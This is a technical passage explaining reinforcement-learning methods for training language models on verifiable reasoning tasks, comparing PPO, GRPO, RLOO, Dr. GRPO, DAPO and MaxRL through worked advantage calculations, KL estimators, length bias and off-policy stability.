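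The value model can be smaller than the policy. With SPPO, a value model with 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as a full-sized one for training a policy with 7 billion, and reduced memory use by 12.8%. Judging how hard a problem is probably takes less capacity than solving it, but *SPPO* tested the smaller value model only for predictions about whole problems. Tracking how the chance of success changes during a long solution may need a larger network. A value model takes extra memory and compute, but it lets PPO learn from a single completion per problem, because the baseline doesn't have to come from other attempts at the same problem.

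## GRPO and the group average

GRPO samples several completions for a problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, in place of a value model's estimate. It then trains the policy on the same completions. Shao and colleagues replaced the value model because it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward.

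### One update, step by step

For each problem in a batch, GRPO samples a group of $G$ completions from the current model, and the verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a completion is its distance from the group's average reward, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{d},\qquad m=\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G),\quad d=\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

In the running example $G=8$ and the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

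$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot0.75^2+6\cdot0.25^2}{8}}=0.433$$

| Completions | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| The other six | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Some programs, including the one used in *ThinkPrior* (2026), divide by 7 instead of 8 when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0 and gets the same advantages.

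Every token in a completion gets that completion's advantage, and the policy then takes PPO's clipped step. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of token $t$ in completion $i$, $k_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ gives every completion the same total weight. This division and the one by the standard deviation both affect how much different problems and answers count.

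With 0/1 rewards, the first update has a simple form. Leave aside the KL term and the division by length, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ over the correct and the wrong completions. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows, the group then contributes

$$\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

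to the gradient. The update moves the model toward its correct answers and away from its wrong ones. The factor in front is 0.433 in the running example and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers are correct.

### The same advantage for every token

Completion 3 factored 360 correctly but then left out a factor of 2 and answered 12. The table compares the advantages from the value model in the PPO example with those from GRPO.

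| Step | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 360 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Forget the factor of 2 | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| Give the answer as 12 | −0.05 | −0.58 |

The GRPO figures are all equal, so GRPO penalizes the correct factoring as much as the mistake. This matters more than the difference in scale, which comes from dividing by 0.433.

Over many completions, this factoring still gets a higher average advantage than omitting the factor. If 60% of completions that begin with this factoring succeed, its advantage averages $0.6\cdot1.73-0.4\cdot0.58=+0.81$. If 5% of those that omit the factor succeed, the mistake's advantage averages −0.46. Giving every step in a completion the same advantage makes the update noisier, but it does not systematically favor the wrong steps. An accurate value model would do better with the same number of samples. However, the standard value model tested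 in *TPPO* predicted the direction of changes within a solution about as well as chance, and little is lost by dropping a model like that.

GRPO can also use step-by-step rewards if a process reward model supplies them. Shao and colleagues standardized the scores of all the steps in a group and gave each token the sum of the standardized scores for its own step and the later ones. In their tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked better than a single score at the end, but step-by-step rewards require another trained model to score the steps.

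### The KL term and its estimator

When PPO trains on preferences, it usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO makes it a separate term in the objective, which keeps the group comparison simple. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible completion, so GRPO estimates it from the sampled tokens. Let $u$ be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is

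$$k=u-\log u-1$$

Researchers call this the K3 estimator. The simpler K1 estimator is $-\log u$. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that both are right on average because, when the tokens come from the current model, $u$ averages 1 and the extra $u-1$ in K3 averages zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training has raised the probability of the first from 0.25 to 0.5.

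| Token sampled | Reference probability | Current probability | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.69 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.09 |

Both columns average 0.14, the true divergence, but K3 varies much less and is never negative.

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that the training program differentiates $k$ for the tokens it has sampled but ignores how a change in the model would change which tokens it samples. With K3 in the objective, the average result at each token is the gradient of the divergence measured in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with each estimator in each position:

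| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the objective | Biased | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the objective (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

Using K1 in the reward also produced the most accurate models, in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. When K1 is in the objective instead, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference model.

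GRPO's KL penalty can become too strong when a sampled token has become very unlikely under the current model. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001, $u$ is 500. At $\beta=0.04$, the penalty pushes the token's probability up with a strength of about 20, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a correct answer in the running example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes multiplying the KL estimate by the importance ratio, which removes the bias and weakens the push on such tokens.

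Many developers now leave the term out. *DAPO* drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. All the later improvements to GRPO that Wolfe reviews in *GRPO++* also omit it.

### The first training runs

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which had already been trained with SFT on mathematics. They used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, sampled 64 completions of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. They updated the policy only once on each batch, so clipping had no effect.

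| Test | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

The Chinese scores rose about as much as the English ones, although the GRPO questions were all in English.

The rewards came from a learned reward model. Shao and colleagues thought GRPO suited such models because developers usually train them to compare answers to the same question. Shao and colleagues trained theirs on answers that a rule had marked right or wrong, so it estimated correctness rather than human preference.

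Six months later, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) paired GRPO with an exact check in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean and gave a reward of 1 when the proof checker accepted one. They sampled 32 proofs for each of about 4,500 theorems and used a KL coefficient of 0.02. With 128 attempts per theorem, the share of problems proved rose only slightly, from 50.4% to 51.6% on a high-school set and from 15.9% to 18.2% on an undergraduate set. The much larger gains in *DeepSeek-R1* made rule-based rewards the usual choice for GRPO.

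### Groups without a learning signal

If the completions in a group are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programs either add a tiny constant to the standard deviation or set the advantages to zero directly. Either way, every advantage is zero, and the group affects the model only through the KL term, if there is one, even though it takes as much compute to sample as any other group.

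The chance of such a group is $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem:

| Success probability $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 96% | 92% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |

The running example would produce no signal about one time in ten. If the model improved until it solved the problem 95% of the time, two groups in three would produce no signal. *DAPO* reports that the share of problems with only correct answers kept growing during training. These groups add nothing to the batch's gradient, so it becomes smaller and noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in this kind of training, recommends recording from the first step of training what share of groups produce no signal, because other measurements can look healthy after learning has stopped.

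### Discarding groups and choosing problems

*DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples new problems until the batch is full. If 40% of groups are discarded, training requires sampling about 1.7 times as many groups. With Qwen2.5-32B and groups of 16, plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Several other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. *DAPO* tested dynamic sampling only on top of the other changes, so the gain over plain GRPO might be larger or smaller.

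Reports differ on how much time and computation dynamic sampling adds. *DAPO* found that total training time hardly changed, because training needed fewer steps and the time for each round of sampling depended mostly on the longest completions. That holds when the hardware would otherwise sit idle waiting for those completions. *Act Only When It Pays* (2025) also finds that dynamic sampling improves the model, but that it requires much more sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that it took more computation and did not improve accuracy with groups of eight. However, the filter that paper describes can remove the correct answers to a problem and keep the wrong ones, whereas *DAPO* removes whole groups, so the result is weak evidence against DAPO's published method.

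Dynamic sampling also does little for the hardest problems. With groups of 16, it would discard a problem with $p=0.005$ more than nine times in ten. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it for concentrating training on problems of middling difficulty, and instead draws more samples for the hard ones. Larger groups for every problem would also help, but the table shows how many samples that would take. Even 64 samples usually contain no correct answer when $p=0.005$, and for problems of middling difficulty most of the extra samples are unnecessary.

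Avoiding unsuitable problems before sampling saves compute. Xin and colleagues kept only theorems that their model proved at a moderate rate over multiple attempts. According to Wolfe, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, likewise removed problems that were too easy or too hard before training. A fixed selection goes out of date as the model improves. *ThinkPrior* estimates difficulty without sampling any completions and scores each problem by $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, the chance that its group will contain both right and wrong answers. The score is highest at $p=0.5$.

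### Partial credit and hints

Partial credit can produce a signal even when no answer is fully correct. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that GRPO accepts any numerical reward and learns from a group whenever the rewards differ. Suppose eight responses to a prompt with three requirements all fail, but two meet two requirements and six meet only one. A 0/1 reward gives no signal. With rewards of 2/3 and 1/3, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as in the running example. The two better responses are therefore reinforced as strongly as correct answers would be, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. This also means that a trivial difference in reward can produce a large update if it is the only difference in the group.

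A hint in the prompt makes a hard problem easier. In the divisor problem, supplying the factorization of 360 would raise the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.60, if the value model's prediction in the PPO example was right. *STaR* used an extreme hint: it gave the model the answer and asked for the reasoning. However, a model trained with hints may learn to solve the problem only when it has them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two related methods. EDGE-GRPO corrects errors in the model's answers to make the advantages in a group more varied. RL-ZVP creates advantages even when all the rewards are equal, basing them on how uncertain the model was at each token. That uncertainty does not show which tokens were right, so it is a weaker guide than a difference in reward.

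### GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE

GRPO was not the first method to use other samples as a baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which dates from 2019, compares each completion with the average of the others in its group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

In the running example, a correct completion has one correct answer among the seven others, so its advantage is $1-1/7=0.857$. A wrong completion has two correct answers among the others, so its advantage is $-2/7=-0.286$. Because a completion's own reward is not part of its baseline, the gradient is unbiased. GRPO's mean does include that reward, but the formula shows that this only multiplies the advantage by 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate would undo. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardizing RLOO's advantages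 gives exactly GRPO's. The real differences are the division by the standard deviation, the clipping, and the position of the KL penalty, which RLOO puts in the reward. Groups with equal rewards give no signal in RLOO either.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO to training on human preferences in the same month that DeepSeek introduced GRPO. The paper argued that PPO's safeguards matter less for a language model than for a robot controller that starts from random behavior, because a trained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In its PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. These experiments used learned reward models, and training on long reasoning may need more safeguards.

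*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) compared RLOO and GRPO in one small test, in which models had to locate items on a screen. RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%, a difference too small to favor either method.

### More samples in place of a value model

PPO with a reward model and a KL penalty can require four models in memory. GRPO needs only the policy if the verifier is an ordinary program and there is no KL penalty. Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody has established a best way to train a value model from a language model, so GRPO also avoids a source of failure by not using one.

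In exchange, GRPO needs several completions per problem, though not necessarily more completions in total. Olmo 3's batches contained 64 problems with 8 completions each, and PPO could use the same 512 completions on 512 different problems. GRPO then has fewer problems per batch, but this may not be a disadvantage, since *VAPO* got slightly better results from PPO with 16 completions per problem than with one.

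The group average is also a noisy baseline. At $p=0.25$, the average of 8 rewards typically differs from $p$ by 0.15, and the average of 64 by 0.05. A value model can use what it has learned from other problems, but its errors can be larger. The value model in *SPPO* predicted a success rate of about 0.5 for problems that the policy almost never solved, where a group of 8 rewards would nearly always average 0.

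The case for PPO is stronger when each attempt takes a long time. An agent may work for hours on one task, and GRPO can't compute any of a group's advantages until the slowest attempt has finished. PPO with a good value model could learn from each attempt as soon as it ended.

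## How each method weighs easy problems, hard problems and long answers

Every method described so far makes correct answers more likely, but they differ in how much weight they give hard and easy problems. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation and by the completion's length sets these weights.

### What each method maximizes

Suppose all samples come from the current model and groups are so large that the average reward on a problem equals its success probability $p$. The average update on that problem is then a multiplier times the gradient of $p$, and the multiplier depends on the method.

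The multiplier is 1 for the plain policy gradient. It is also 1 for RLOO and for PPO with $\lambda=1$, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when rewards are 0 or 1. Its average update is therefore

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big)$$

SFT on correct samples averages $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the correct completions only. The plain policy gradient equals $p$ times that average, because wrong completions add nothing to it. The average itself is then

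$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,r=1\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\log p$$

This assumes that every problem counts equally, however many correct samples it has. If every accepted sample counts equally instead, easy problems supply more of the training data, and the multiplier goes back to 1.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived all three objectives.

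| Method | Maximizes | Multiplier | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, RLOO | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| SFT on correct samples | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole row. SFT gives a problem with $p=0.1$ nine times the multiplier of one with $p=0.9$. GRPO gives both the same multiplier, 1.7 times that of a problem of medium difficulty. It therefore gives as much extra weight to nearly solved problems, which have little room for improvement, as to hard ones.

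The size of the update also depends on the gradient of $p$, which shrinks near 0 and 1. In the toy case with a single parameter, where $p=\sigma(\theta)$, that gradient is $p(1-p)$. At the three values of $p$ in the table, the updates are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for the plain policy gradient, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for GRPO, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for SFT. GRPO's update is still largest on problems that the model solves half the time. On the easiest problems, single advantages get very large, but the update from the whole group does not. *What Broke & Why* warns that these problems can seem to dominate GRPO's updates.

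The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the mix of problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. The division raised the share of the gradient that came from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Real groups are also too small for the formulas to hold exactly. With eight samples and $p=0.1$, 43% of groups contain no correct answer, and the average multiplier drops from 3.3 to 2.3 for GRPO and from 10 to 5.7 for SFT. At this group size, the average multiplier cannot exceed 2.65 for GRPO or 8 for SFT, however hard the problem is. To get 95% of the large-group update, GRPO needs 11 samples per group at $p=0.5$ and 69 at $p=0.05$.

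Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. All three rise whenever $p$ rises, so maximizing any of them on a single problem also maximizes $p$, and a model that solved every problem every time would maximize all of them. Davis and Recht compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, which give similar results with enough data, but they add that the choice may affect how training proceeds. Real training stops long before every problem is solved, and all the problems share one set of parameters, so the weight each objective gives to a problem could still affect what the model learns.

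### One wrong answer in a group of eight

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies some of the verifier's mistakes. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, but one passes, perhaps because the tests are weak. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces the mistake about one and a half times as strongly as a correct answer in the running example, which gets +1.73. Without the division, the two advantages would be much closer, at +0.875 and +0.75.

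The reverse happens on a nearly solved problem. If all eight answers are correct but the verifier rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

### Why wrong answers grow longer

Suppose that two of the wrong answers in the running example have 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both have an advantage of −0.58, which GRPO divides by the number of tokens. Each token gets a penalty of 0.0058 in the shorter answer and 0.00058 in the longer one. The policy gradient itself doesn't divide by length and gives every token the full advantage. GRPO therefore makes long wrong answers unlikely more slowly than short ones, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, GRPO favors the shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push.

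In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out this length bias and the bias from the standard deviation. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. The length bias is another possible explanation for part of the growth.

PPO's formula has no length bias, but implementations often introduce one by dividing by the length of the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five of the popular open-source implementations they checked, including the one for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The practice is older than GRPO, and they suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every piece of text has the same length.

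### Dr. GRPO

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is $r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$, or +0.75 and −0.25 in the running example, and the program divides the sum over tokens by a constant, such as the maximum allowed length. Apart from PPO's clipping, this is RLOO with a slightly different learning rate.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. When the reward leveled off, only GRPO's answers kept growing. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. The team found the same pattern with a small Llama model that had received extra mathematical pretraining.

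So Dr. GRPO saved tokens but did not make the model noticeably better at mathematics. The experiments also removed both divisions at once, so they don't show how much each one contributed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some separate evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in length. In that paper, a fine-tuning method that learned from correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than a version that learned only from correct ones.

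*What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

### Averaging over tokens

*DAPO* corrects the length bias in another way and keeps the division by the standard deviation. It adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the total number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)$$

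If a group contained only the two wrong answers above, the weights would be as follows, with a maximum length of 2,000 tokens for Dr. GRPO.

| Method | Weight of a token in the short answer | Weight of a token in the long answer | Long answer's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/200 | 1/2,000 | 50% |
| DAPO | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 91% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 91% |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens within a group equally, but DAPO's formula gives each token less weight when a problem leads to long answers. If both answers were ten times as long, each token's weight would fall to 1/11,000 in DAPO's formula, while Dr. GRPO's constant divisor would leave it unchanged (if the length limit allowed such answers).

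*DAPO* argues for the change because GRPO teaches the model too little from each reasoning step in a good long answer. It also argues that GRPO penalizes long answers too weakly when they are bad, often because they have turned into repetition or gibberish. In tests with Qwen2.5-32B, averaging over tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but training became steadier and answer length grew more smoothly.

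Changing how training treats answers that hit the length limit made a bigger difference. At first, *DAPO* penalized these answers even when the reasoning was sound but unfinished. Ignoring them raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. Later, *DAPO* added a penalty that grows steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, and accuracy rose from 38% to 41%.

### Tests of the two divisions

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using six mathematics benchmarks. One comparison always subtracted the group's mean, but divided the advantages by the standard deviation of either the group, as in GRPO, or the whole batch. The batch version did clearly better on base models (models that have had only pretraining), with both easy and hard training problems. It divides every problem's advantages by the same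 number, so it has no bias toward very easy or very hard problems.

Another experiment removed the division by the standard deviation. This made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all rewards were equal and the standard deviation became tiny, but made little difference on hard ones. The experiment used the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so the division changed the size of the steps but not the balance between problems. It therefore provides little evidence about GRPO's bias.

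Other results favor GRPO's division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with its own parameter, and GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. In the toy case, GRPO's update is about ten times as large as the plain policy gradient's at $p=0.01$ but only twice as large at $p=0.5$, which explains why GRPO does better on hard problems. The benefit was much smaller on a real language model. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 360 million parameters trained on GSM8K reached 29.3% with GRPO and 27.5% with RLOO.

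The results on length are also mixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over tokens helped the base version of Qwen3-8B, particularly on hard problems. But with the already post-trained version, GRPO's original averaging learned faster and finished with higher accuracy on most datasets. They think this model already reasoned well enough that giving every token equal weight was unnecessary or even harmful. Noise may also play a part, because a long completion's gradient sums many terms and tends to vary more, and dividing by length reduces its influence. *VL Norm* (2025) is designed to keep this benefit without the bias. It chooses weights that minimize the variance while keeping the average update correct, and reports better results than the other kinds of averaging across model sizes, length limits and tasks.

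Removing the length bias hardly matters for some purposes. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and incorrect samples with and without the bias, and the trends were the same.

Ignoring answers that hit the length limit also worked less consistently than *DAPO* suggests. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it helped a lot with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000, which is close to the limit in *DAPO*. At the higher limit, most of the answers it removed were repetitive or never ended, so they were little use for training.

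### MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes the case for maximizing $\log p$, and calls its method MaxRL. The argument starts from a link to pass@k:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

The plain policy gradient keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most on hard problems, where a single attempt seldom succeeds.

Averaging over the correct ones among $N$ samples gives the first $N$ terms. If at least one sample is correct, this average is $\nabla_\theta\,p/p$ in expectation. That happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the multiplier is

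$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}=1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{N-1}$$

and the $k$th term on the right, times $\nabla_\theta\,p$, is the gradient of pass@k divided by $k$. Taking more samples therefore moves the objective closer to $\log p$. With the plain policy gradient, more samples only reduce the noise. *RL2ML* (2026) keeps this exact match between the samples and the objective in a wider family of methods between plain reinforcement learning and $\log p$.

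MaxRL needs only one change to GRPO's advantage, which is to divide by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the running example, this gives +3 to the correct completions and −1 to the others. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has almost the same average update as MaxRL if it weights problems equally, but it never uses the wrong answers, which MaxRL uses to reduce noise.

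The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with the given number of attempts in two small experiments. In one, the 360-million-parameter model trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. In the other, a 3-million-parameter model learned to solve mazes. Both experiments used 128 samples per problem. The PKPO method maximizes pass@k directly, here with $k=16$.

| Method | GSM8K, 1 | GSM8K, 16 | GSM8K, 1,024 | Mazes, 1 | Mazes, 16 | Mazes, 256 |
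|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| PKPO | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL scored 4 points higher than GRPO with one attempt per problem and 35 points higher with 1,024. During training, GRPO and RLOO pushed the success rates of most problems toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out. A problem provides no training signal once its success rate falls to 0, so MaxRL could keep learning from more of the data.

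On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a short run could favor GRPO.

The objective alone doesn't predict which method will do best. PKPO maximizes pass@16 and RLOO maximizes pass@1, yet MaxRL beat each of them on its own measure. This fits Davis and Recht's view that the methods have closely related objectives and may differ in the course of training. Still, how much weight hard problems get does seem to matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also tried weighting problems by $p(1-p)$, which favors medium difficulty, and maximizing $\sqrt p$, which favors hard problems less than $\log p$ does. On GSM8K with 2,048 attempts, MaxRL beat the $p(1-p)$ weighting by about 30% and the $\sqrt p$ objective by about 20%.

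With larger models, the gains in single-attempt accuracy were smaller. The same paper trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO with one attempt. With many attempts, it did better than both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight cases, and it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to find a correct answer equally often.

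That saving requires a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer. With a majority vote over thousands of samples from the 4B model instead, MaxRL scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and GRPO scored 72.4%. On the harder BeyondAIME, MaxRL scored 14.0% and GRPO scored 7.0%.

MaxRL is also more sensitive to false positives than GRPO. If the only accepted answer in a group of eight is wrong, it gets an advantage of +7 and the others get −1. MaxRL gives the most weight to hard problems, where false positives already do the most damage. On nearly solved problems, MaxRL is safer than GRPO. If the only rejected answer in the group is correct, it gets −1 instead of GRPO's −2.65. The derivation assumes 0/1 rewards and fresh samples, and the experiments used only one update per batch.

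## Keeping updates stable when samples are out of date

Each method's objective assumes that the current model wrote every sample. In large training runs this is rarely true, because the samples usually come from a slightly older version of the model, and the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities even for the same version. These differences can build up until training collapses.

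### Why the sampler and the trainer differ

Developers often split a batch of samples into parts and update the model after each part. *DAPO* and *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax on its reasoning model, both describe 16 updates per batch. The last update uses samples generated by the model as it was 15 updates earlier.

Many developers also train asynchronously, sampling new completions while the model learns from earlier ones. Completions vary greatly in length, and hardware would sit idle if training waited for the longest. That waste matters at current scales. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites for example a model called Beam, trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, used PipelineRL, a system that sends new weights to the sampling program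 without pausing it, so different versions of the model can generate the beginning and end of one completion.

Even with identical weights, the two programs disagree, because they do the same arithmetic in a different order and round the results. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format, where $(0.5+0.5)+2=3$ but $0.5+(0.5+2)=2$. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect before any training, when every importance ratio should be exactly 1:

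| Number format used for sampling | Tokens with a ratio more than 0.05 from 1 | Error in the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | Almost none | 0.4% |
| BF16 (16 bits, less precise) | 11.5–12.8% | 3.1–3.4% |
| FP8 weights (8 bits) | 34.7% | 11.4% |

One BF16 implementation had a much larger error of 28.2%. With FP8 weights, about one token in ten already had a probability ratio outside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

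Such errors can prevent learning. In MiniMax's first runs, the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only about 0.9, and the reward did not increase. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked.

### Why exact correction is unusable

In theory, a weight on each completion corrects the mismatch exactly. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the samples, the weight is the product of the importance ratios of all the tokens:

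$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_t\rho_t$$

Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that about 95% of the ratios are within 10% of 1. The weights average 1 at any length, but they become extremely uneven as completions get longer. The last column shows how many equally weighted samples the weighted ones are worth.

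| Tokens in the completion | Median weight | Effective share of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | About 1 in 70 billion |

At 10,000 tokens, nearly every completion counts for nothing, and the estimate depends on extremely rare completions with enormous weights.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't correct for the text before the token or the rest of the completion, which determines the reward. Both still come from the older model. A token may lead to success more often when the current model continues from it than when the older one did. Per-token ratios are therefore a good approximation only while the two models are close.

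### Entropy collapse and the higher clip

Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. At each token position it is $-\sum\pi\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of each possible token. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 if one of the two has a probability of 0.99. In *DAPO*'s first runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups of completions became nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse. Such groups give GRPO no learning signal, and the model stops discovering alternatives.

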